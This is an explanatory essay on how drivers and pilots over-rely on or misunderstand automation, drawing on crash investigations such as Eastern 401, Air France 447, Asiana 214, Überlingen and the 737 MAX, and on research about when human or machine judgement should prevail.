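All of these drivers relied too much on the car. To show that overconfidence caused a crash, investigators would also need evidence that the driver believed the car could cope, and that the driver would have behaved differently without that belief. They can rarely establish either.

The NTSB's case for the San Antonio crash is reasonable but indirect. The driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand how BlueCruise worked, yet he kept looking away after two alerts in half a minute. He declined an interview with the board but told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may simply have wanted to find a charger and studied the map for longer because the car kept itself in its lane, without thinking about the car's abilities at all.

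Drivers also look at screens when they steer for themselves, and this slows their reactions. The board cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which people driving manually faced a sudden hazard just after looking at something inside the car. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they reacted in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. Distraction is therefore dangerous even without automation, but automation lets drivers stay distracted for longer before the car drifts and they feel the need to look up.

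Alcohol is an even clearer alternative explanation in Philadelphia. In 2023, crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver killed 12,429 people in the United States, and very few of those deaths could have involved hands-free driving. A driver with that much alcohol in her blood, using a phone and going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, could easily have hit the Hyundai in a car with no automation. BlueCruise may have made it easier to use the phone, but it may also have kept the car in its lane until the crash, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

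Boredom can produce the same behaviour without changing what drivers believe. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* cites research showing that drivers' minds tend to wander when driving is monotonous, as supervising automation often is. A driver may look straight ahead and still miss a hazard, and a camera that tracks the eyes won't detect that the driver's mind is wandering. This might explain some of the late reactions on the Gothenburg track, but it doesn't explain so well the 95% of drivers who said they had expected the car to act.

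The experiments give better evidence about overconfidence than the crashes do, because crashes usually have several causes and it's rarely possible to say how much each one mattered. The experiments show that people who expect a car to deal with an obstacle can fail to respond to it even when they are sober, watching the road and not holding a phone. The field studies show that drivers disengage more as they use the automation more, which fits growing trust but also boredom and habit.

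### Early reports and videos of sleeping drivers

Automation sometimes plays a smaller role in a crash than it first appears. A 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, turned out to involve a driver override, though early reports attributed it to the car's automation. A driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator or turning the wheel while it is on. A driver who does that is controlling the car, so the crash isn't an example of a driver relying too much on automation, even if the system was running shortly before.

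Drivers' first accounts are also unreliable. The driver in Philadelphia correctly told police that the car was in "auto drive", but she said she was doing no more than 64 mph when she was doing at least 72. Data from the car can settle such questions, but it isn't always available. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what BlueCruise had detected saved nothing from the crash, so investigators had to rely on other parts of the car.

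Videos of drivers apparently asleep in moving cars are good evidence that this kind of misuse happens, but they are almost useless for estimating how often. People don't film or share clips of drivers who are watching the road, some of the sleepers may be pretending, and a popular clip can circulate for years. Automation also makes a sleeping driver easier to film, because an ordinary car usually leaves its lane soon after the driver nods off. To estimate how often people sleep at the wheel of Level 2 cars, researchers would need cabin recordings from a representative sample of journeys.

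Even a genuine image of a driver can mislead. Investigators found no evidence that the San Antonio driver was fatigued, and data from the Ford's camera show that his eyes were moving between the map and the road. But the camera also took one picture, two seconds before the crash, and anyone who saw it alone would probably conclude that he was dozing. His head is resting on or near the headrest, his left eye looks closed and his right eye is only partly open.

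## What goes wrong when pilots depend on flight automation?

Some airline crews have crashed after they stopped watching their instruments. Others misunderstood what the automation was doing, or lost control after it disconnected. Overconfidence explains part of this, but investigators have usually found other causes too, including confusing displays and a lack of practice. The evidence is better than for most car crashes because airliners carry recorders that store the crew's voices and the aircraft's movements, but they can't show what pilots believed or where they were looking.

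### Eastern 401: an autopilot that had stopped holding altitude

On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was about to land in Miami when the green light confirming that its nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the crew abandoned the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet, and switched on the autopilot while they investigated.

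The first officer, who had been flying, took the light apart and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain may have pushed the control column as he turned to tell the flight engineer to go below and check the wheel. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the two autopilots was on, could switch off altitude hold. The autopilot then stayed on in a mode called control wheel steering, which kept the nose at the angle the pilots had last set.

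A fixed nose angle keeps an aircraft level only if the thrust stays the same. In the last 160 seconds, one or both pilots reduced the thrust several times, probably to slow down, and the aircraft began to sink. The NTSB thought they had most likely looked only at their airspeed indicators.

The altimeters would have shown the descent, and the altitude-hold light would normally have gone out. But the autopilot's lever did not move, so a pilot who glanced at the lever would have seen nothing wrong. At 1,750 feet, 94 seconds before impact, a half-second chime warned that the aircraft had left its selected altitude, and nobody mentioned it. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The crash killed 101 people, including two who died of their injuries more than a week later.

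The investigators found that nothing on the aircraft had failed before impact except the two bulbs in the light. They concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, because the light had distracted them. They also warned about overreliance more generally, since pilots had testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected. But this testimony doesn't show how much this crew trusted the autopilot.

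Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, classifies the accident as overreliance on the autopilot, while Gawron uses it as an example of distraction by another task. They can both be right, because without an autopilot one of the pilots would have had to keep flying, however puzzling the light was. The crew may have relied on the autopilot to hold altitude without ever considering how reliable it was.

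The pilots also misunderstood the autopilot's control wheel steering mode. NTSB found that the autopilot was still on, although FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary, attributes the crash to an autopilot disconnection that nobody noticed. Eastern did not allow its pilots to fly in control wheel steering, so they had little chance to learn how light a touch would change the aircraft's path. NTSB thought this rule might have made the mode harder to understand.

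A controller in Miami made the opposite mistake and doubted a correct reading. About half a minute before the crash, his radar display showed the aircraft at 900 feet. His doubt was reasonable, because he knew the display sometimes showed false altitudes for a few sweeps. So he asked the crew only how things were "comin' along out there", and he was reassured when they asked to turn back towards the airport.

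### Air France 447: a stall after the autopilot disconnected

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested outside the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing everyone. This account comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

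| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Displays and warnings | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. Stall protection is lost. | Airspeed readings collapse, and an alarm signals the disconnection. | The copilot on the right takes control and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 to 2:10:50 | It climbs at up to about 7,000 feet per minute and loses speed. | A list of faults appears. None tells the crew that the airspeed readings disagree. | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, then asks him to descend. |
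| 2:10:51 | It approaches a stall at about 37,500 feet. | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. | The copilot on the right applies full thrust and keeps pulling up. |
| About 2:11:42 | It is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled. | The captain returns, and the copilots tell him they have lost control. |
| 2:14:28 | It hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up. | Ground proximity warnings have been sounding for 11 seconds. | Nobody has identified the stall. |

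Unlike the Eastern crew, these pilots knew within seconds that the autopilot had disconnected. They also had little to do at first. In BEA's simulation of the first 50 seconds, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left if nobody had touched the controls, but its altitude would hardly have changed. BEA attributed the copilot's first sharp pull to surprise, and perhaps to a false drop of about 300 feet in his displayed altitude, but it could not establish why he kept pulling.

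The displays gave the crew poor information. The computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds, but the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots fear flying too fast. About 50 seconds after the stall warning began, the copilot on the right said, "I have the impression we have speed", and cut the thrust to idle.

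He may also have followed the flight director, a pair of green bars that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished and returned several times. When they returned just before the long stall warning, they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA thought they had probably influenced him. If so, this was automation bias. However, BEA had to reconstruct the bars' position because the recorder did not store it.

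The stall warning then became misleading. It depended on the angle at which air met the wing, and the computers treated readings of that angle as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. By then, probably only an exceptional crew could have recovered.

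The Air France copilots had less than a minute before their aircraft stalled. A crew with more time can work around confusing displays. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had an engine break apart after it left Singapore in 2010. The plane's screens listed so many faults that the crew spent much of the next 90 minutes working through them, sometimes repeating the same actions. They eventually set the list aside, worked out what was still functioning and landed safely.

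BEA also studied 13 earlier flights on which airspeed readings had failed in A330s and similar A340s. The autopilot disconnected on every flight, but all the aircraft stayed within their safe limits. None of the crews seem to have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells pilots to set a known nose angle and thrust. The stall warning sounded on nine flights, and many of the pilots who heard it doubted it. So the Air France copilots were typical in missing the procedure and disregarding the warning. Their long climb was unusual, although on another flight, in 2003, both pilots had pulled up after the same kind of failure.

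Lack of practice convincingly explains part of what happened. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised simulated stalls at about 10,000 feet, where an aircraft has a wider margin before it stalls, and had known the stall was coming. An internal Air France review had also found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly by hand.

BEA concluded that training and warnings like these could not reliably make crews respond as designers expected. It did not list overreliance as a cause. Wickens places the accident among those in which people intervene wrongly because they don't understand what the automation is doing. The copilot may have believed that the aircraft still had its stall protection, which would fit this explanation. His initial pull fits it less well, because he knew the autopilot was already off.

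### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that was not controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather. The radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*. The crew therefore had to judge the descent by eye, with help from lights beside the runway.

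According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was soon too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. But this mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel, which was above the aircraft, so it started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed.

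At 500 feet, the airspeed had just reached the correct 137 knots, and the runway lights showed the aircraft slightly above its proper path. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, calls these reassuring signs deceptive, because the speed was still falling fast. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of the roughly 700 it needed, which put it about 25 seconds from the ground. Either the idle engines or the descent rate should have led the crew to abandon the landing.

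The pilots noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The tail hit a sea wall at 106 knots, when the correct speed was 137. Lift at a given wing angle varies with the square of speed, so the wing was producing only (106/137)², or about 60%, of the lift it would have produced at the correct speed. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The NTSB's probable cause included the badly managed descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the delay in climbing away. The NTSB thought fatigue, workload, expectation and reliance on automation had all impaired the monitoring. The pilot flying had also received too little training in visual approaches, and neither Boeing's manuals nor Asiana's training had explained the automation well enough.

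Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, as saying that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". His remark combines two faults, overreliance and incomplete understanding, that can occur separately. A pilot may know exactly what HOLD means and still fail to check the speed. Another may check the speed less often because he wrongly thinks the autothrottle is maintaining it. The second pilot is overconfident about one function in one mode, even if he has a fairly low opinion of automation in general.

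### When the machine is working but in the wrong mode

The Eastern autopilot and the Asiana autothrottle both worked as designed, but Wickens counts such cases as automation failures because the machine did not do what its users expected. Figures for how often autopilots break down leave these failures out, since tests of the equipment would find no fault.

In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg while descending far too steeply. French investigators thought one likely explanation was that the crew had confused two descent modes and got a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have gone down nearly four times as fast as the crew intended.

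Pilots can guard against this by checking what the aircraft is doing as well as the mode they set. The Strasbourg crew's instruments showed a descent rate of thousands of feet per minute, just as the Eastern crew's altimeters showed the lost height. But a pilot who feels sure of the mode has less reason to look. Because misunderstanding a mode can lead to poor monitoring, investigators can't assume that poor monitoring began with too much trust.

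### How much flying skill do pilots lose?

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether long use of automation weakens pilots' ability to fly without it. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine flights and faced unexpected problems in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They flew some parts with the autopilot, some by hand, and some by hand using only basic instruments, without computed guidance. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers measured the share of tasks on which a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

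The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and move the controls was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*), working out the next navigation step and recognising when an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

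This split agrees with a 1976 review by Wallace Prophet, which found that pilots who stopped flying kept well-learned control skills much longer than they remembered procedures. The split probably occurs because pilots who use an autopilot still see the instruments every day, but the map display removes the need to work out where the aircraft is.

Casner's study tested pilots at only one point in their careers, so it can't show how good they were before they came to depend on automation. The sample of 16 pilots was also small. If one pilot in ten had badly lost the ability to fly by hand, a random sample of that size would still have about a 19% chance of including none of them (0.9^16). The pilots also knew they were being tested, whereas BEA thought surprise had badly affected the Air France crew.

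Other evidence suggests that control skills do fade somewhat. In a 2010 simulator study of airline pilots, Ebbatson and colleagues found that those who had recently flown more by hand performed better, particularly at holding a steady speed. Recent practice seemed to matter more than long experience. This is consistent with Casner, because a skill can be good enough for an ordinary approach and still be less precise than it was. The study doesn't prove that practice caused the difference, since pilots who fly well may choose to switch off the autopilot more often.

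The three accidents involved different skills. The Eastern crew could have stopped the descent with a gentle pull, so their handling was not the problem. The Asiana pilot had trouble planning a descent by eye, which is mostly a thinking skill. On Air France 447, the copilot's first inputs were far too large for an aircraft at that height, but the crew's failure to recognise the stall mattered more, because lowering the nose early enough would have saved the aircraft. Practising hand-flying on ordinary approaches might have helped the Asiana pilot but would have done little to prepare anyone for a stall at 38,000 feet.

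### Why counts of overreliance are unreliable

Nobody has a trustworthy figure for the share of accidents that overreliance causes, and any estimate depends heavily on the categories an analyst uses. Gawron reproduces a table of 14 accidents between 1989 and 1992 in which pilots or controllers had lost track of the situation. The table doesn't list overreliance on automation as a cause of any of them. But for one, a crash on take-off with the flaps wrongly set, it lists an automation failure that left the captain without information. Another analyst could reasonably have called that overreliance on the system that failed.

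A related analysis of 143 incident reports listed overreliance and distraction as separate possible reasons for poor monitoring. An analyst using those categories for Eastern 401 would have to choose one, even though the crew were both distracted and relying on the autopilot. Two careful analysts could therefore get different totals from the same accidents.

Incident reports are voluntary, and pilots can report only the lapses they notice. A pilot who ignores the altimeter for four minutes while the autopilot works perfectly will probably never notice the lapse. Pilots who do report may leave out important details. BEA found that crews had described some earlier airspeed failures so imprecisely that the importance of the failures became clear only when someone analysed the flight data.

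Because accident investigators know how a flight ended, they can overestimate how unusual the crew's behavior was. Suppose crews go four minutes without checking their altitude on one flight in 100, and, independently, one flight in a million descends unexpectedly in a way that only such a check would catch. In 100 million flights, there would be about a million lapses and one crash. Investigators would find the lapse in that crash and might well call it extraordinary, although about a million other crews had done the same and landed safely.

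### Is complacency an explanation?

Gawron quotes the confidential American database that collects these incident reports, which defines complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An investigator can observe that a crew didn't look at an instrument, but can rarely tell whether the crew was self-satisfied. The crew's assumption that all was well may also seem unjustified only because the aircraft crashed.

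Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study human error, made a broader version of this criticism in 2004. They argued that complacency is a folk model, a label that sounds like an explanation but only renames what happened. If an investigator concludes that a crew missed a descent because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed descent, the explanation is circular and no evidence could disprove it. Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that researchers define complacency as boredom, overconfidence and contentment, among other things, which have different causes and would need different remedies.

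The Strasbourg crash shows how blaming overreliance or overconfidence can obscure a more useful explanation. Gawron repeats a 1996 account that gives the crash as an example of pilots becoming too reliant on automation and too confident in it. If the crew had confused two modes, making the two settings look different on the panel would have helped much more than telling them to be less confident.

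Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept of complacency in 2008, replying that researchers can measure it and test predictions about it. They have a good case when it comes to experiments. Several laboratory studies have found that people do worse at monitoring a machine than at doing the same task by hand, which is evidence of an effect even without a crash.

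Accident reports seldom include such a comparison. To show that the autopilot made the Eastern crew complacent, investigators would need to know how often similar crews check the altimeter while repairing a light, with the autopilot on and with one of them flying by hand. The L-1011's flight recorder stored 62 measurements, but none showed where the pilots were looking.

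## When human and machine disagree, which should prevail?

Neither the human nor the machine should always prevail. A machine with a much better record will be right in most disagreements, and when a crash is seconds away there is rarely time to check. But a failed sensor can make the same machine wrong again and again, and the crew may have good evidence of this. The answer also depends on how much harm would result from following the human or the machine when they are wrong.

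### Überlingen: a crew that followed the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL Boeing 757 with two were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until they are closest. At that altitude, it alerts the crew 48 seconds before that point and tells them what to do at 35 seconds. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes the sequence of events.

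| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing 757 | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The crew prepare to descend | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: climb. The crew descend | TCAS: descend. The crew descend | |
| 21:35:03 | | | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew report their TCAS descent | Is busy at another screen |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: climb faster | | |
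| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down. Giving the controller priority was consistent with the Tupolev's flight manual, which described controllers' instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. DHL had trained its pilots to follow TCAS.

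The German accident investigators thought the machine should have prevailed. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) accepts that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but adds that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The controller had a worse basis, because he was working alone at two screens and maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from their left. His radar could not have shown him that the 757 was descending until 16 seconds after TCAS had told its crew to descend.

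Still, the controller's instruction might have prevented the collision if the 757 had stayed level. The planes collided because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS, so having both crews follow the same rule would have mattered more than whether the controller or TCAS gave the better instruction. International rules had allowed either choice by leaving the decision to the pilots' best judgement.

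TCAS also had a weakness: it can reverse its instructions if a crew does the opposite of what it advised, but only under certain conditions. One is that the aircraft it would now tell to climb must already be more than 100 feet above the other. The BFU found that these two aircraft, descending together, never met the conditions.

The same conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier. According to the FAA, a controller mixed up two flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS told them to climb, while a DC-10's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots could see each other, and the 747 dived under the DC-10, seriously injuring nine people on board. After Überlingen, the European air traffic organisation's position was that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding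 the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

TCAS needs a pilot to carry out its instructions, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters takes control itself. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain and compares its projected path with the map (Niedober, 2014). If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright at the last second, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

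In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Lockheed helped develop Auto GCAS and has an interest in the count. Some of those pilots might have recovered without help, though the unconscious student almost certainly would not have.

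Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, states that the system can prevent 98% of these.

Auto GCAS seldom overrules pilots who know what they are doing. Its designers gave it three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots can also override it. In testing, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, so its failure rate under similar conditions is unlikely to exceed about one in 560 recoveries.

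Pilots nevertheless put up "fierce resistance", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation to air safety investigators. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the system avoided activating needlessly and flew recoveries much as the pilots would have.

Distrust and an incomplete analysis of accident data both slowed the adoption of Auto GCAS. Shapiro reports that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. When Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the decision in 2003, he found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. Auto GCAS has saved about one pilot a year since 2014. At that rate, it would have saved about 20 more during the delay of roughly two decades. This is only a rough estimate, because the early version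 might not have worked as well and the fleet has changed.

### The odds in a disagreement

Suppose a human and a machine must each choose between two actions, only one of which is right. The machine chooses correctly 99.9% of the time and the human 99%, and their errors are independent. This is what would happen in 100,000 decisions:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 98,901 | 999 |
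| Machine wrong | 99 | 1 |

The human and the machine disagree 1,098 times, and the machine is right in 999 of those cases, or 91%. A quicker way to get the same answer is to divide the machine's odds of being right, 999 to 1, by the human's, 99 to 1. This gives odds of about 10 to 1 that the machine is right when they disagree.

Evidence of a fault can make the human more likely to be right in a disagreement, even when the machine is ten times as reliable overall. Suppose a light warns that two sensors disagree, and it comes on in half the cases where the machine is wrong but in only 1% of those where it is right. Among the disagreements between human and machine, the light would be on in about 50 of the 99 cases where the human is right and about 10 of the 999 where the machine is right. With the light on, the human would be right in 83% of disagreements.

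Operating the machine outside its domain has a similar effect. If heavy snow cut the machine's accuracy to 90% and the human's to 97%, the human would be right in 78% of disagreements.

Human and machine errors may also not be independent. Fog can hide a stopped lorry from both a driver and the car's cameras, and then both the driver and the car will treat the road as clear.

The harm each mistake would do can matter more than whether the human or the machine is more likely to be right. A TCAS manoeuvre typically moves an aircraft only 300 to 500 feet up or down, so following a false instruction usually does little harm. If ignoring a correct instruction does 1,000 times as much harm as following a false one, a crew should follow even an instruction that has only a 1% chance of being right. This argument fails when following the machine could destroy the aircraft.

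### The 737 MAX: one faulty sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the wing seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* describes a similar malfunction that killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight five months later. Bellamy (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed 89 findings on the Lion Air crash. They blamed a combination of the misaligned sensor, poor reporting and training, flaws in the design of MCAS and weak oversight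 of its certification.

The pilots should have prevailed on both flights. They were right to pull up, and they had evidence of a fault, because the captain's instruments showed different readings from the first officer's. But they could not easily override MCAS. A switch on the control column stopped it for only a few seconds. Two other switches cut power to the motor it used, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew didn't know that it was pushing the nose down.

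On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault, used those two switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots used them too, but by then their aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail's trim by hand, and they turned the trim's power back on. So a pilot can know the right response, have the authority to carry it out, and still lose control.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond in particular ways, but Kahn and colleagues quote the NTSB's finding that the crews did not respond as assumed. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and not act if they disagree substantially.

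### Qantas 72: three sensors were not enough

A computer with two sensors can detect that one is wrong but may be unable to identify which. With three, it can usually ignore the one that disagrees with the others. The Airbus A330 has three units that supply sensor data, but on 7 October 2008 the computers on one A330 still acted on false readings from a single unit.

ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, explains why the flight computers pitched Qantas flight 72 down on its way from Singapore to Perth. When one reading differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike in the data but not for spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers pushed the nose down as if to prevent a stall. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured,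 12 of them seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted and landed.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and similar A340s, a record that would normally justify trusting the computers. But the crew had good reason to doubt them that day, because the autopilot had disconnected two minutes before the first dive and they had been getting a stream of mostly false warnings.

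The captain later said that pulling back on his stick had no effect at first. Even so, giving him full authority might not have prevented many injuries, because the command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds. Airbus redesigned the software, and that protects passengers better than expecting pilots to override such a brief command.

### Formulas and expert judgement

Psychologists compared human judgement with simple formulas long before they studied self-driving cars. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as how well students would do or whether prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate.

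*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate. One likely reason for the formulas' advantage is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person may not.

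This research supports fixed rules for decisions that pilots make often and airlines can check afterwards, such as whether an aircraft is too fast to continue an approach. It is much weaker evidence about whether a person or a computer should steer. The experts in these studies usually made one prediction from a set of facts, which researchers could compare with a recorded outcome. Drivers and pilots act continuously, and each action changes what happens next. The most dangerous situations may also be too rare for anyone to have tested a formula on them. For driverless taxis, Waymo's crash rates are far better evidence than an analogy with predicting reoffending.

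Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The expert should overrule the formula because it doesn't account for the injury, which will keep him at home. The false readings on the 737 MAX were a similar reason to overrule the machine. But people find such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that experts who were free to overrule a formula made more bad changes than good ones.

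### When a human makes a good machine worse

Letting a human overrule the machine could combine the strengths of both, but only if the human can tell when the machine is wrong. In the 100,000 decisions above, the machine alone makes 100 errors, and someone who settled every disagreement correctly would cut this to 1. Someone who overrules the machine in 90% of the disagreements where they are right, but also in 20% of those where they are wrong, corrects 89 errors and adds 200, raising the total to 211. To improve on the machine, this person would have to overrule it at more than ten times the rate when right as when wrong.

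*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. When the human was the better of the two, the combination beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

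At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task are probably better at judging when to accept advice about it.

This meta-analysis covers experiments published by mid-2023, and a later trial had a similar result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult the AI model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using ordinary references. Access to GPT-4 helped the doctors very little, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors using ordinary references.

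A supervising driver has much less time than a doctor reading a case, and overruling a car may cause different harm from overruling a machine's diagnosis. So these averages can't predict how well a driver and a car will do together, but they undermine the assumption that adding a human check can only help.

### Abandoning a machine after one mistake

Skitka's students followed false advice from a computer, but people also reject good advice. In one experiment in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people could earn money by forecasting how well business students would do, and had to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model made mistakes but was more accurate than the participants, and even people who had seen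 it outperform them tended to reject it. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, by contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people estimating things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. National security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, discounted the algorithm's advice more than ordinary people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

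The two studies are compatible. Most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's had, and the studies often differed in whose judgment they compared with the algorithm's. A new owner might therefore trust a car too much until it brakes for no reason, then trust it too little. The Tesla driver who stopped using the system for a month after it braked suddenly fits this pattern, although he may have been right to avoid it.

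Expert pilots may be particularly inclined to prefer their own judgement. ASASI lists the crash of an American Black Hawk helicopter that killed 11 people as an example of distrust in automation, and asks why the crew were reluctant to use it.

### Airbus, Boeing and the last word

A crew may have only seconds to act, so designers settle many disagreements in advance. Airbus sets hard flight limits, while Boeing lets the pilot override its limits. Kahn and colleagues reproduce an FAA summary of both companies' principles. Under Boeing's principles, the pilot has final authority, both crew members are responsible for the flight, and automation is an aid. Under Airbus's, automation must keep the aircraft within its normal limits and must not work against the pilot there unless safety absolutely requires it.

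Hard limits help when a pilot has to react instantly. With a mountain ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will keep the wing just short of a stall. A Boeing pilot has to find that point by feel.

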